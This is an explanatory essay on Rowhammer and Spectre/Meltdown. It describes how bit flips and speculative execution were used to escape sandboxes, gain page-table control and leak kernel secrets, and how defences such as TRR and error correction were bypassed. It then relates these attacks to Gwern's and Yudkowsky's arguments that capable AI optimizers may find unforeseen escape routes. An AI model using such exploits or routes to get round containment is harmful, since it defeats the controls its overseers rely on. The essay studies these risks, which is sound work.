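# Rowhammer and Spectre as precedents for AI systems that exploit what their designers left out of the model

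## How can a program change memory it never touches?

Rowhammer and Spectre are two families of attack on computer hardware. Rowhammer, which researchers described publicly in 2014, corrupts data in a computer's main memory by repeatedly reading other data nearby. Spectre and its relative Meltdown, which became public in 2018, recover secrets from small differences in how long a processor takes to perform operations. Both can work even when the software under attack has no bugs. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence, including Gwern Branwen and Eliezer Yudkowsky, have taken such attacks as a warning that a capable optimizer (any process that searches for options scoring well on a goal) may find ways through a system that its designers never considered. How well the attacks support that argument depends a good deal on the engineering details.

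Engineers build computers in layers. Transistors and capacitors are at the bottom, followed by memory chips and processors, the operating system, and finally the programs people use. It would be impractical to think about capacitors while writing a spreadsheet program, so people who work on one layer rely on an abstraction of the layer below, a simplified description that lets them use it without thinking about how it is built. The usual abstraction of memory is a long series of numbered boxes, each of which keeps whatever a program last put in it.

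Such a description comes with invariants, which are statements that a design assumes are always true. One is "reading memory changes nothing", which most programmers never state. A proof that one program cannot alter another's data depends on this invariant, and so does a sandbox, a program that confines untrusted code to a small set of harmless actions. If the hardware breaks the invariant, the proof is still logically valid, but it no longer describes that machine.

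### How opening one row drains another

Main memory consists of DRAM (dynamic random-access memory). Each bit is stored in a cell, a tiny capacitor with a transistor for a switch, and the presence or absence of charge stands for a 1 or a 0. The cells form a grid, and a wire called the wordline runs along each row and controls all of its switches at once. To read anything in a row, the chip opens the row by raising the voltage on its wordline, which lets the charge flow out of the cells into a buffer. This empties the cells, so the buffer writes the charge straight back. The chip must then close the row by lowering the voltage before it can open another row in the same block.

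Capacitors this small leak charge, so a cell keeps its value only for a limited time. The standard for DDR3, the generation of memory common in the early 2010s, guarantees at least 64 milliseconds. Within that time, the memory controller, the circuit that sends commands to the memory chips, has to refresh every row by opening it so that the buffer restores the charge in its cells.

A program can cause errors in neighboring rows by making the chip open the same row many times between refreshes. Each opening and closing swings the voltage on the wordline, which disturbs the rows on either side and makes some of their cells leak charge much faster than usual. If one of these cells loses too much charge before its next refresh, the buffer reads the wrong value and writes it back at full strength. The hammered row itself is safe because every opening recharges it.

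In *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, Kim, Daly and colleagues (2014) tested 129 memory modules from three manufacturers and caused bit flips in 110, including every module from 2012 and 2013. In the worst case, about one cell in 1,700 was vulnerable. Of three modules they studied more closely, the most sensitive had its first error after a row was opened 139,000 times.

The attack needs about 139,000 openings of a row. A chip takes about 50 nanoseconds to open a row, close it and be ready to open it again, so the attack takes just under 7 milliseconds (139,000 × 50 ns = 6.95 ms). A refresh window of 64 milliseconds has room for 1.28 million openings, about nine times as many. The refresh interval is therefore far too long to protect a cell whose neighbour is under attack, though it is ample for a cell left alone.

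The effect also appeared on ordinary computers. Kim and colleagues wrote a short, unprivileged program that only read memory, but in a way that made the chip repeatedly close and reopen rows. It flipped more than 22,000 bits over two runs on one Intel machine, and 59 on an AMD machine that accessed memory about half as fast. A control program that repeatedly read a single address caused no errors, because the controller opens the row once and serves every later read from the buffer. The damage therefore comes from opening and closing rows, not from reading itself. Tests with writes in place of reads gave the same pattern.

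The team wrote that disturbance errors violate two invariants: a read should not change data at any address, and a write should change data only at its own address. Different rows usually belong to different programs or to the operating system, so a program that reads only its own memory can corrupt memory that belongs to others.

Researchers are less sure why the voltage swings have this effect. Kim and colleagues could not examine individual devices within the chips and offered three hypotheses: electrical coupling that partly opens the switches in the next row, stray conductive bridges between cells, and high-energy charge carriers that lodge in neighbouring rows. *RowHammer*, a 2019 retrospective by Mutlu and Kim, who both worked on the original study, reports that at least two large manufacturers later confirmed all three as potential causes. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026)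 addresses the gap between experiments on chips and models of the devices, which is still a research topic.

A manufacturer that screened out the leakiest cells would have missed nearly all the cells that hammering can flip. In each of the three modules, the team identified roughly a million cells that lost their charge soonest when left alone, and only 700, 220 and 19 of these also flipped under hammering.

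### From a flipped bit to a stolen permission

Kim and colleagues believed that an attacker could use such errors to take control of a machine, but they did not demonstrate it. In 2015 Seaborn and Dullien did so with two working exploits, which they described on the blog of Project Zero, Google's team for finding security flaws. They saw bit flips on 15 of the 29 laptops they tried, though they did not consider the sample representative. Dullien later developed a theory of the "weird machine", the unintended computer that an attacker gets by pushing a system into states nobody planned for.

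The first exploit broke out of Native Client, a Google sandbox that Seaborn worked on. Native Client inspected a program's machine code before running it and accepted only instructions from a safe subset. The check was sound as long as the code stayed the same, but hammering changed the code after it had passed. The exploit could use about 13% of the possible bit flips in one standard sequence of instructions. A suitable flip turned a jump that could land only in approved places into one that could land anywhere. The sandbox relied on the assumption that "memory locations don't change without being written to", and its own logic could not have revealed that the assumption was false.

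The second exploit ran as an ordinary Linux program and gained access to all of the computer's physical memory. Operating systems keep programs apart with page tables. When a program uses an address, the processor looks it up in that program's table to find the number of the physical page that holds the data and what the program may do there. These permissions are a few bits stored in the same DRAM as everything else. If one bit of a page number flips, the entry refers to a different physical page. If that page holds one of the program's own page tables, the program can edit the table to give itself access to any physical page. The operating system doesn't block this because no instruction has broken a rule.

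The same cells tend to flip each time, so an attacker relies less on luck. In tests by Kim and colleagues, more than 70% of the vulnerable cells failed in all ten rounds. An attacker can first find out which cells flip, then arrange for something valuable to be stored there.

### What the manufacturers already knew

DRAM makers already knew about the electrical effect. They had dealt with disturbance errors since the Intel 1103, the first commercial DRAM chip, by isolating cells better and testing finished chips. One production test, called "hammer", wrote to each cell a thousand times and checked that its neighbours had kept their values. Kim and colleagues needed at least 139,000 accesses to cause an error, more than a hundred times as many. In 2012 Intel filed several patent applications about "row hammer", the earliest of which became public while Kim and colleagues' paper was under review.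 Seaborn and Dullien also found countermeasures in a new standard for low-power memory, although it did not mention rowhammer by name.

They suggested that vendors may have seen only a reliability problem and assumed that it was too hard to exploit. But in 2003 Sudhakar Govindavajhala and Andrew Appel had shown how a program could use random memory errors to escape from a Java virtual machine, another kind of sandbox. So both the physical effect and a way to exploit a flipped bit were public years before anyone published an attack that combined them. The makers knew about disturbance but apparently treated it as an accident that happens at some low rate. They do not seem to have asked what someone could do by causing it on purpose, in a chosen spot, as often as necessary.

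### The repairs, and what happened to them

The obvious remedy is to refresh memory more often. Kim and colleagues calculated that the worst modules would need a refresh interval of 8.2 milliseconds instead of 64, and that memory would then spend between 11% and 35% of its time refreshing. Smaller increases in the refresh rate help only somewhat. After Seaborn and Dullien updated one laptop's startup firmware, bit flips took almost forty minutes to appear instead of less than five. They guessed that the update had raised the refresh rate.

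Error-correcting memory stores extra bits that the hardware can use to repair errors. The common scheme corrects one wrong bit in a block and detects two. If three or more are wrong, corrupted data may pass as correct. Kim and colleagues found 2,248 blocks of 64 bits in a single module that each had three vulnerable cells, and concluded that the scheme was not failsafe.

Their own proposal was PARA, for probabilistic adjacent row activation. Whenever the controller closes a row, it tosses a heavily biased coin, and with probability *p* it opens one of the two neighbouring rows, chosen at random, which refreshes it. At *p* = 0.001 each neighbour has a probability of 0.0005 of a refresh per opening. For a bit to flip, the neighbour must miss out 139,000 times in a row, and the chance of that is

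(1 − 0.0005)^139,000 ≈ e^(−69.5) ≈ 6 × 10^(−31).

An attacker who tried in every 64-millisecond window for a year would make about 490 million attempts, with a total probability of success of about 3 × 10^(−22). PARA keeps no records that an attacker could overload, and in simulation it slowed programs by about 0.2% on average even with *p* five times higher. But the controller must know which rows are physically adjacent, and manufacturers did not disclose this.

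The figure depends heavily on the 139,000, though, and that number has since fallen. *From Fleet to Lab* (Taneja and Qureshi, 2026) reports that by 2020 some chips had bit flips after 4,800 openings of the row on each side, and that recent DDR5 memory, the current generation, needs between 5,000 and 12,000. Taneja and Qureshi design for 3,000 on each side. At that level a victim row gets 6,000 chances of a refresh, and the original setting of PARA would miss all of them about one time in twenty (0.9995^6,000 ≈ 0.05). The remedy is to raise the probability of a refresh. Taneja and Qureshi use 1 in 150, which causes more refreshes even when nobody is attacking.

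Most manufacturers instead shipped target row refresh, which appeared in DDR4. It keeps a short list of the rows that seem to be under heavy use and refreshes their neighbours. According to *Loaded Dice* (2026), a paper on probabilistic defences, the list typically has between 4 and 28 entries for each bank, a block of many thousands of rows. Attackers got past it by hammering so many decoy rows that the tracker missed the rows next to their real target. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* lists a series of such bypasses and attributes the weakness to the design, because anyone who works out how the tracker operates can build a pattern to evade it. Manufacturers kept the details proprietary, but this only delayed the bypasses.

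DDR5 resisted for longer because its trackers have fewer blind spots, and an attack must stay synchronized with thousands of refresh operations to hit them. In *Phoenix*, Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered these trackers and built an attack that corrects its timing whenever it misses a refresh. The attack, public since September 2025, flipped bits on all 15 devices tested and gave full control of a production desktop system in as little as 109 seconds. The error correction inside DDR5 chips did not stop it, according to the Zurich group's disclosure, quoted in The Hacker News' *RowHammer Attack* (2025). SecurityWeek's *Rowhammer Attack Demonstrated Against DDR5* reported that all 15 devices came from SK Hynix, so the result is strong for the largest DRAM maker but does not show whether other manufacturers' devices are vulnerable.

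Graphics processors (GPUs), which also run most large AI models, have their own memory, and for a decade nobody had demonstrated Rowhammer on it. In 2025 a team at the University of Toronto did so with GPUHammer, which flipped bits on an NVIDIA A6000 card to degrade the accuracy of a machine-learning model. In 2026 GDDRHammer and GeForge went from the graphics card into the computer's main memory and took control of the whole machine. Both worked only when the IOMMU, a unit that restricts which parts of main memory a device can reach, was off. It is off by default in BIOS settings, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*. A third attack that spring, GPUBreach, succeeded with the IOMMU on.

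NVIDIA advised switching on error correction, which was enough against GPUHammer and GDDRHammer because they produced only 16 and 758 flips per gigabyte. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, found that these numbers were low because the attacks put as much effort into decoys as into the rows that did the damage, and because the card merges many repeated requests before they reach memory. After working around both problems, the team got 114,488 flips per gigabyte on the same model of card and 377,552 on another. At that density, some flips fall in the same block. The team found 387 pairs, which error correction can detect but not repair, and two triples, which it can miss altogether. They then escalated privileges on an A6000 with error correction on. They could exploit even detected errors, because the card takes about 10 milliseconds to stop a program after detecting one, and the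 program can use the corrupted data in the meantime.

A defence can also fail because of its own assumptions. Microsoft protects memory in its Azure Cobalt 200 processors with Sigries, which combines two sound methods. In normal use, a small tracker counts row openings. If too many rows become busy, the controller switches to random refreshes, as PARA does. Taneja and Qureshi point out that each method is safe only if a row has no earlier openings when that method takes over. Suppose a row can safely be opened 3,000 times. The random method may let it reach 2,500, within the limit, but after the switch back the tracker starts from zero and allows another 1,500, for a total of 4,000.

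Microsoft's engineers had seen a similar gap at the switch in the other direction, and had limited it to one hour a year for each section of memory. But the processor has thousands of sections. Taneja and Qureshi calculated that an attacker who targeted them in turn would find a gap open 70% of the time and could expect a failure after about one second, compared with 13 years with PARA alone. They did not attack a real machine, and they had to infer Sigries's settings because Microsoft has not published them.

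The most thorough repair is a counter for every row, which Kim and colleagues had considered and rejected as too expensive. JEDEC, which sets memory standards, added it to the DDR5 specification in April 2024 under the name per-row activation counting (*ARTA*, 2026). The chip counts each time a row is opened and alerts the system when a count gets too high. Decoys no longer work because the chip tracks every row, and Marazzi and colleagues regard a principled defence of this kind as mandatory for future devices. But DDR5 systems in use at the time of Google's account did not support it, and Taneja and Qureshi expect vulnerable modules to stay in service for more than a decade, partly because cloud companies reuse memory from retired servers. They put the slowdown from per-row counting at about 8.4%, whether or not an attack is under way.

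Users notice when such defences slow their memory. Antipov (2026) reported in the Russian trade press, in *Безопасность за чужой счёт. AMD замедлила DDR5 ради защиты от гипотетической атаки*, that by October 2026 AMD had slowed DDR5 memory to protect against an attack with no real incidents so far. DRAM designers now also have to deal with disturbances other than hammering. *ColumnKeeper* (2026) proposes defences against one of these, ColumnDisturb.

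Counting can also delay other programs, because when a count runs high, the memory pauses for extra refreshes and any program that needs it then has to wait. An attacker may be able to cause these delays deliberately or measure them. *JENGA* (2026) describes how to use counter-based defences to disrupt systems that depend on predictable timing, and *Understanding and Mitigating Covert Channel and Side Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) deals with the information leaks that Rowhammer defences introduce.

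## How do Spectre and Meltdown leak secrets from correct programs?

A side channel is a way to learn a secret from a physical by-product of computation, such as the time it takes. Delays that depend on what other programs are doing are one kind. Researchers had practical timing attacks on cryptography by 1996. For two decades, such attacks revealed only information about work a program actually did, so programmers could focus on protecting the few routines that handle secret keys. Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues (2019), in *Spectre is here to stay*, point out that this limit no longer holds. Spectre and Meltdown leak data from operations that never took place according to the instruction set, the description of the processor that programmers work from.

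### Caches and guesses

A processor may have to wait several hundred clock cycles for a value from main memory. To avoid this, it keeps copies of recently used data in caches, which are small, fast memories on the chip. A program gets the same value whether or not the cache holds a copy, but a cached value arrives sooner. The difference in time is measurable even between levels of cache. A read from the nearest level may take 3 cycles, and a read from the next may take 12 or more.

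Caches are part of the microarchitecture, the internal workings of a processor that the instruction set does not describe. Programs on the same processor often share them. An attacker can clear a piece of shared data from the cache, let another program run, and then time a read of the same data. If the read is fast, the other program must have used the data.

Processors also save time by guessing. A program often reaches a branch, a point where its next step depends on some condition, before the value that decides the condition has arrived from memory. In speculative execution, the processor uses its branch predictor, a record of how earlier branches turned out, to pick the likelier path and continues along it. If the guess was right, the processor has saved the waiting time. If it was wrong, the processor restores its registers from a saved copy and discards the results, losing little time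 compared with waiting. Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018), in *Spectre Attacks*, found that their attack still worked on an Intel laptop chip when 188 simple instructions separated the branch from the leak.

The clean-up restores everything that the instruction set describes, but data that the processor fetched on the wrong path stay in the cache. Designers had assumed this did not matter for security, because a leftover copy in the cache cannot change the result of any program.

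### A check that the processor guesses past

Suppose a program holds a list of 16 public values and returns them by position. Before returning a value, it checks that the requested position is within the list. A secret byte lies elsewhere in the program's memory, where position 1,000 would be if the list were that long. The check is correct, so no request can make the program return the secret.

An attacker first sends many valid requests, which train the branch predictor to predict that the check will succeed. The attacker then asks for item 1,000 when the length of the list is not in the cache. While the processor waits for the length, it goes ahead as if the check had succeeded and reads position 1,000. If the byte there is 84 and the program next looks that value up in a second table, the processor also fetches entry 84. When the length arrives, the processor discards both reads, and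 the program correctly refuses the request.

Entry 84 is still in the cache, though. A byte has 256 possible values, so the attacker reads each of the 256 entries in the second table and times each read. Only the read of entry 84 is fast, so the secret byte is 84.

The attack works on a program without bugs, but the program must contain a check followed by a read and then a second read whose address depends on the value returned by the first. Attackers who can run their own code inside the program, such as a script on a web page, can supply this sequence themselves. Kocher and colleagues did this in Google's Chrome with a script that read private memory from the browser process running it.

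They also attacked the processor's predictions of where a program will jump. Some instructions jump to an address that the program looks up as it runs, and the processor guesses the destination from past jumps. It records only some of the address bits, so jumps in an attacker's program can determine the guess for a jump in a victim's program. The victim then speculatively runs a fragment of its own code that would never normally run at that point. In a demonstration on Windows, the team found a usable fragment in a system library that ordinary applications load.

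Kocher and colleagues confirmed the vulnerability on three generations of Intel processors, on AMD's Ryzen, and on several ARM-based Samsung and Qualcomm phone processors. Their unoptimized demonstration read about 10 kilobytes per second. At that rate, copying 8 gigabytes would take more than nine days, but copying a password or an encryption key would take a fraction of a second once the attacker knew where it was.

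### Meltdown and the late permission check

In a Spectre attack, the victim program leaks memory that it is allowed to read. Meltdown needs no victim program because the attacker's own program reads the memory of the kernel, the core of the operating system. The processor is supposed to block this read, but it does so too late to prevent the leak.

Before 2018, the major operating systems placed the kernel in every program's address space because this made switching between the program and the kernel faster. A permission bit on each page of memory marked the kernel's pages as off limits to the program. The kernel usually had access to all or most of the computer's physical memory, including other programs' data.

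When a program tries to read a kernel address, the processor should stop it by raising an exception. The vulnerable processors did raise one, but only after they had fetched the data and let later instructions start to use it. *Meltdown* (Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues, 2018) describes a race between those instructions and the exception. If the instructions leave a trace in the cache before the exception takes effect, the attacker can recover the data by timing memory accesses, as in Spectre.

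The team read kernel memory at up to 503 kilobytes per second, with errors in 0.02% of the data. At that speed, copying 8 gigabytes would take about four and a half hours. The attack worked on seven Intel laptop and desktop processors and on two Intel server processors rented from cloud companies. On one of the desktop chips, it recovered passwords saved in the Firefox browser.

Lipp and colleagues could not get Meltdown to leak kernel data on AMD or ARM processors. But they saw those processors run instructions beyond an illegal read, so they thought a faster version might succeed. According to Communications of the ACM, Meltdown affects most Intel processors and some ARM designs, but apparently none from AMD. Spectre therefore applies to more processors, but Meltdown is much easier to use where it works because the attacker doesn't need to study any particular victim.

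### Several discoveries in a few months

Meltdown exploits out-of-order execution, which goes back to an algorithm that Robert Tomasulo published in 1967, and speculative processors had been in common use for about two decades by 2017. Jann Horn, a 22-year-old researcher at Google's Project Zero, found both flaws in April 2017 and told Intel, AMD and ARM on 1 June, according to the Taipei Times (2018). When a team at Graz University of Technology later reported Meltdown to Intel, the company replied that they were the fourth group to report this class of attack within months. Gruber (2018) quotes this from a Wired account, in which Paul Kocher, who helped discover Spectre, calls it "a crazy coincidence".

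Anders Fogh, who nearly found Meltdown himself, disagrees in *Behind the scenes of a bug collision* (2018). He compares processor research to mapping unknown country, where everyone starts from the same published map and so reaches the same frontier. In 2013, researchers showed that a processor does much of the work of a forbidden kernel read before blocking it, which reveals the kernel's layout but not its contents. By 2016, others had shown that branch prediction leaks information too, so published research covered the areas all around Meltdown, which was still unknown.

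Fogh calls this account speculation, and oversights are easier to see in hindsight. Few people expected to find anything there. In March 2017 Fogh took the idea to Daniel Gruss and Michael Schwarz in Graz, but all three were so sceptical that they put it aside. Thomas Dullien, who uses the pseudonym Halvar Flake and had co-written the first Rowhammer exploits, did encourage him. In July Fogh published his unsuccessful attempt to read kernel memory.

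The discoveries were also less independent than the count suggests. Lipp and colleagues write that they began investigating because of activity around a Linux patch, after Horn had told Intel about his findings. The patch, KAISER, was based on the Graz group's work and designed to stop programs from finding out where the kernel lies in memory. The sudden effort to get it into Linux hinted at a more serious problem.

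Some warnings were much older. Security specialists complained in 1995 that hardware protection mechanisms got far less scrutiny than software, and that this was harder to justify as processors became more complex. Hackaday's *Spectre and Meltdown Attackers Always Have the Advantage* (2018) mentions a paper from the early 1990s that warned about fetching data into the cache across privilege boundaries. In 2005 Colin Percival and Daniel Bernstein each described cache-timing attacks on cryptography. This work made clear that caches leak, though it did not predict Spectre. Lipp and colleagues say that industry and researchers had accepted such leaks as "a necessary evil for efficient computing". DRAM makers had taken a similar view of disturbance errors.

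### Why the rules of a language are not enough

Browsers routinely run untrusted code, and much of their protection against it comes from the programming language. JavaScript gives a script no way to refer to memory outside its own objects, and the system that runs the script inserts checks to enforce this. Some researchers had used the same approach to build operating systems in which programs shared one address space and only the language kept them apart.

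Mcilroy and colleagues, who worked on V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, concluded that a programming language's rules cannot keep data confidential on today's processors. Most of the checks that enforce those rules are branches, and a processor can predict a branch's outcome and run the code after it before the check finishes. The team built a procedure they call a universal read gadget, which obeys every rule of its language and can still read any bit of memory in its process. They made working attacks in C++, JavaScript and WebAssembly, another language for web pages.

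Part of the argument is mathematical and does not depend on any particular chip. A correct processor can be in many internal states that all correspond to one state in the official description. If an optimization makes some of these states faster than others, a program that can read a clock can tell them apart.

Browser makers made their clocks less precise, which slows the attack but does not prevent it, because a program can repeat the operation until the timing differences add up to something the clock can measure. If each repetition adds a difference of δ and the clock is accurate to within B, about B/δ repetitions are enough. With a difference of 3 nanoseconds and a clock that ticks every 1,000 nanoseconds, that is about 334 repetitions. A clock a thousand times coarser makes the attack about a thousand times slower. Switching an optimization off after a certain number of uses is not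 a practical fix either, because the optimization would then save only a fixed amount of time, which is negligible in a long computation.

The team also measured how much software repairs would slow V8. Adding an instruction that halts speculation at every branch made a standard set of JavaScript tests take 2.8 times as long. Replacing indirect jumps with a sequence that avoids the usual predictor made them take 1.52 times as long. A third method adds arithmetic that turns an out-of-range position into a harmless one even during speculation, and a general version of it slowed the tests by 19%. The team proved that the general version works in their model of a processor that speculates on branches. But a V8 engineer later added an optimization that accidentally removed some of the protections, because they appear to do nothing in normal execution.

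None of these methods helps when the processor guesses that a read does not depend on an earlier write that is still pending. *dfence* (2026) gives an example in which a program overwrites a secret with zeros, but the processor speculatively reads the old value. Mcilroy and colleagues write that this type of attack, Variant 4, "defeats everything we could think of". Chrome's developers instead put pages from different sites into separate processes, so that a malicious script has fewer secrets within reach. This makes the hardware and the operating system responsible for the protection again.

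The attacks are strong evidence that programming-language rules failed to protect secrets on the processors of 2019. The claim that software cannot fully fix the problem rests partly on what one expert team tried, and others have since made progress on parts of it. *Triosecuris* (2026), for example, presents a formally verified protection against attacks that redirect a program's jumps during speculation.

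### The repairs and the later variants

By luck, a repair for Meltdown already existed. *A New Doctrine for Hardware Security* (2020) explains that this repair, KAISER, removes the kernel from each program's address space, so Meltdown cannot read it. Lipp and colleagues confirmed that KAISER blocks Meltdown on Linux, except in a few small regions that Intel's architecture requires to stay in the address space. Windows and Apple's systems adopted similar measures.

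Spectre has been much harder to fix. Kocher and colleagues called every software or microcode remedy a stop-gap. They also warned that keeping speculative reads out of the cache until the processor had confirmed them would not be enough, because speculation also affects other timings, such as when a multiplication unit becomes free. Hardware researchers still proposed several designs of this kind. *SoK* (2023), a survey of hardware defences, cites a 2021 attack that broke such schemes.

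Schneier (2018), in *More Spectre/Meltdown-Like Attacks*, reported seven more attacks by November 2018, and another team showed how to carry out Spectre over a network. Minkin, Moghimi and colleagues (2019), in *Fallout*, used the store buffer, a component that nobody had explored for this purpose, to read data that the kernel had recently written. Schneier had expected worse flaws, including some that would let attackers change or delete data, but the later attacks described here only read it.

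The attacks continued in 2026, against processors that had received years of fixes. In August, two researchers at MIT got past Intel's and AMD's defences by using the few nanoseconds between when a defence cleans up the processor's state and when the processor uses it. Bada (2026) reports in *Huit ans après Spectre, des chercheurs contournent encore eIBRS et Safe RET* that they read the Linux password file in 18 minutes, and that AMD issued a fix while Intel preferred to pay a bounty. The attack, called TONTOU, reads 5.47 bytes per second, according to Antipov (2026) in *18 минут и пароль root у хакеров*. At that speed, 18 minutes yields about 5,900 bytes, which is plenty for a password file. The attack is almost 2,000 times slower than the 2018 demonstration, though the targets differ too much for a fair comparison.

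In September the VUSec research group disclosed Branch Target Reuse, a Spectre attack that affects Intel, AMD and Arm processors. *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the attack targets just-in-time compilers, which browsers, language runtimes and the operating system kernel use to translate programs into machine code as they run. The attack can leak the hash of a Linux administrator's password in minutes, according to *New Spectre Attack Leaks Linux Root Password Hash in Minutes* (Underhill, 2026).

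*Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (2026) describes two attacks developed after browser makers made their clocks less precise. One could read arbitrary memory in Firefox, and the other stole login tokens from web applications.

The flaw also affects newer designers' processors built on RISC-V, an open instruction set that any company may use. Researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center and KU Leuven found that commercial RISC-V chips from SiFive and T-Head were vulnerable to all the major Spectre variants, and they read kernel memory on one of them at 338 bytes per second. SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026) notes that software defences for other processors do not carry over directly. These chips use a different instruction set but have the same weakness, so the cause is more likely to be speculation itself than one company's mistake.

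### A faulty device and an incomplete description

Rowhammer is a failure of the device. If engineers could perfectly isolate memory cells from their neighbours, the attack would disappear and nobody would have to change the description of memory.

A processor can be vulnerable to Spectre even when every transistor does what its designers intended and the program's official results are correct. Mcilroy and colleagues therefore call these vulnerabilities design flaws rather than ordinary processor bugs. Information leaks even in their mathematical model, which leaves out electricity and includes only a machine with hidden internal states and a counter. Meltdown is closer to an ordinary mistake, since AMD's processors apparently avoided it without giving up speculative execution.

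Kocher, Horn and colleagues (2019) explain in *Spectre Attacks*, a set of conference slides, that designers could no longer get easy gains from low-level physics, such as higher clock rates, so they looked for speed elsewhere, including in speculation. Physics therefore played a part in how the problem arose, but an attacker who uses Spectre exploits the logic that designers built on top of the physics. "Physics below the abstraction" describes Rowhammer accurately but Spectre only loosely, because in Spectre's case the abstraction left out time and a layer of deliberate engineering.

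To fix Rowhammer, memory makers have to make their chips meet a guarantee that programmers already rely on. Processor makers had no equivalent guarantee to meet for Spectre, because instruction sets did not specify what a computation may reveal through its timing. Kocher and colleagues argue that a lasting solution requires instruction sets that specify this and processors that conform to them.

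## What do Gwern and Yudkowsky conclude from such cases?

Gwern Branwen, an essayist who writes about computing and AI, sees attacks like Spectre as one example of a way of thinking that burglars, stage magicians and video-game players also use. The essay *On Seeing Through and Unseeing* describes this way of thinking in abstract terms. A system W appears to consist of a few Xs but really consists of many Ys, which form an entirely different system, Z. A hacker ignores the Xs, learns how Z works, and uses the Ys to change W.

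One of Gwern's examples is a burglar named Bill Mason, who wanted to get into a hotel office with a well-guarded door. Mason considered the hotel's plasterboard as well as the rooms and doors a guest would think of, so he broke into the suite next to the office and cut through the back of a closet with a drywall knife.

Rowhammer and Spectre both fit the pattern:

| | Rowhammer | Spectre |
|---|---|---|
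| W, the system | A computer that keeps programs out of each other's memory | A program that refuses improper requests |
| Xs, its apparent parts | Numbered boxes that keep their contents | Instructions that run in order and leave only their official results |
| Ys, its actual parts | Capacitors, switches and wordlines | Caches, branch predictors and guessed instructions |
| Z, the system they form | A circuit in which using one row drains the next | A machine whose speed depends on what it did recently |

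The pattern ends with the hacker changing W "however I like", which overstates both attacks. A Rowhammer attacker can flip only the vulnerable cells and needs one in a useful place. A Spectre attacker only learns something from W and doesn't change it. Gwern's essay nevertheless uses speculative execution as an example, for which it cites Mcilroy and colleagues, and it also includes side channels that measure a computer's electricity and heat. It does not mention Rowhammer, which fits the pattern better.

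Gwern also explains why people miss such gaps. Users check that a system handles everyday cases correctly, but they don't ask whether it can do anything else. When something odd happens, they assume their picture of the system is only slightly inaccurate, although even one small anomaly can mean it is fundamentally wrong. This describes the DRAM makers fairly well, since they apparently saw disturbance errors only as a reliability problem.

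### Weird machines

Gwern presents the essay as an extension of work by Dullien, who co-wrote the first Rowhammer exploits. Security researchers were using the term "weird machine" informally before Dullien defined it precisely in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (2017). According to Dartmouth's *What are Weird Machines?*, they used it to describe advanced attacks as finding a machine hidden inside the target and programming it with carefully chosen inputs.

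Dullien starts from the machine that a programmer has in mind, which is a set of states with rules for moving between them. A program imitates this machine on a real computer, which has far more possible states. Some of these correspond to states of the intended machine, and others occur briefly during transitions between them. Dullien calls the rest weird states.

When a computer enters a weird state, the program keeps applying its usual rules to data they were never meant to handle. Each input from the attacker then acts as an instruction to a computer that nobody designed, called a weird machine. An exploit is a program for this machine that breaks one of the original system's security guarantees. Because the machine has no documentation, attackers have to find out by experiment what each instruction does, and defenders find it hard to prove that no harmful program exists.

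Dullien lists programming mistakes, hardware faults and copying errors as sources of weird states, and gives Rowhammer as his main example of a hardware fault. In his simplified computer, a state consists of the contents of memory, the program and the line that runs next. A Spectre attack leaves all of these as the programmer intended, so it produces no weird state by this definition. Gwern uses the term more loosely, to cover any hidden machinery that an attacker can use.

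### Does a backdoor have to exist?

Gwern argues that backdoors "must exist unless carefully engineered away", because the properties we rely on do not exist at the lower levels. A permission, for instance, is a few bits in a page table, stored as charges in capacitors, and nothing about the capacitors themselves makes those charges a permission.

The premise is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. A property can be absent from the parts of a system and still hold reliably for the whole. A sound tyre keeps its pressure for months, although no molecule of the air inside has a pressure. AMD's processors also store permissions as ordinary bits, and they apparently resisted Meltdown. Whether a property holds depends on what the lower level can do, which someone has to find out case by case.

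Dullien's paper contains a counterexample. He describes a small server that stores up to 5,000 password-secret pairs. Anyone who submits a stored password receives the matching secret, and the server deletes the pair. Passwords are 32 bits long, so an attacker who makes *n* attempts should have a chance of at most *n*/2³² of getting someone else's secret. Dullien wrote this server in two ways and let the attacker pause the program at any moment and flip any one bit in memory, apart from a few protected cells, which is much like an ideal Rowhammer attack.

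The first version keeps its pairs in a plain list and searches the whole list every time. The second is faster because it stores each pair with a pointer to the next one. One flipped bit is enough to defeat the faster version. The attacker first stores a few pairs around the victim's, then flips a bit so that a pointer leads one cell too far. The server now reads one of the attacker's own secrets as if it were a password. When the attacker submits that secret, the server "deletes" three cells starting from the wrong place, which overwrites the victim's password with the number 12. The attacker submits 12 and receives the victim's secret.

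The same ability is almost useless against the plain list. Dullien argues that whatever an attacker can do by flipping a bit, an attacker who can't flip bits could do with at most 10,000 extra steps. Under the server's guarantee, those steps raise the chance of success by at most 10,000/2³², or about 1 in 430,000.

The proof covers one flip in a toy computer whose program the attacker cannot alter, and it leaves readers to check two of its steps against the code. Real Rowhammer attacks can cause many flips and can change programs. But the plain list shows that an attacker can break a low-level invariant without gaining anything, because the list is simple, not because it has any special defence against flipped bits. Dullien thinks such safety is the exception, since an attacker can exploit even a program with little more than a linked list. Gwern's claim is therefore a good reason to search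 a complicated system for backdoors, but it does not prove that one is there.

### Agents whose options we cannot list

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, is more concerned with the attacker than with the system. He explained his view in 2015 in several short pages on Arbital, an online reference site. The page *Cognitive uncontainability* describes agents whose full range of possible strategies we cannot hold in mind or sharply bound.

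The familiar reason an agent can surprise us is that it is more intelligent than we are. If you could predict every move of the chess computer Deep Blue, you could play at least as well as it does. But an agent that is less capable than we are overall can also surprise us, because it searches among options that people find hard to think about. Yudkowsky suggests that most anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour are of this second kind.

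Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) is small enough to search completely, so even a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies. Yudkowsky adds that this holds only if the agent can't use its transistors as a radio, get onto the internet and pay a bystander to punch the opponent. The condition is needed because the computer that plays the game is part of a much more complicated world.

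He calls a domain rich, relative to our own intelligence, when it meets two conditions:

1. It is too large and irregular for us to search for all the best strategies.
2. What we know of its rules doesn't let us easily rule out a given event or show that some goal is out of reach.

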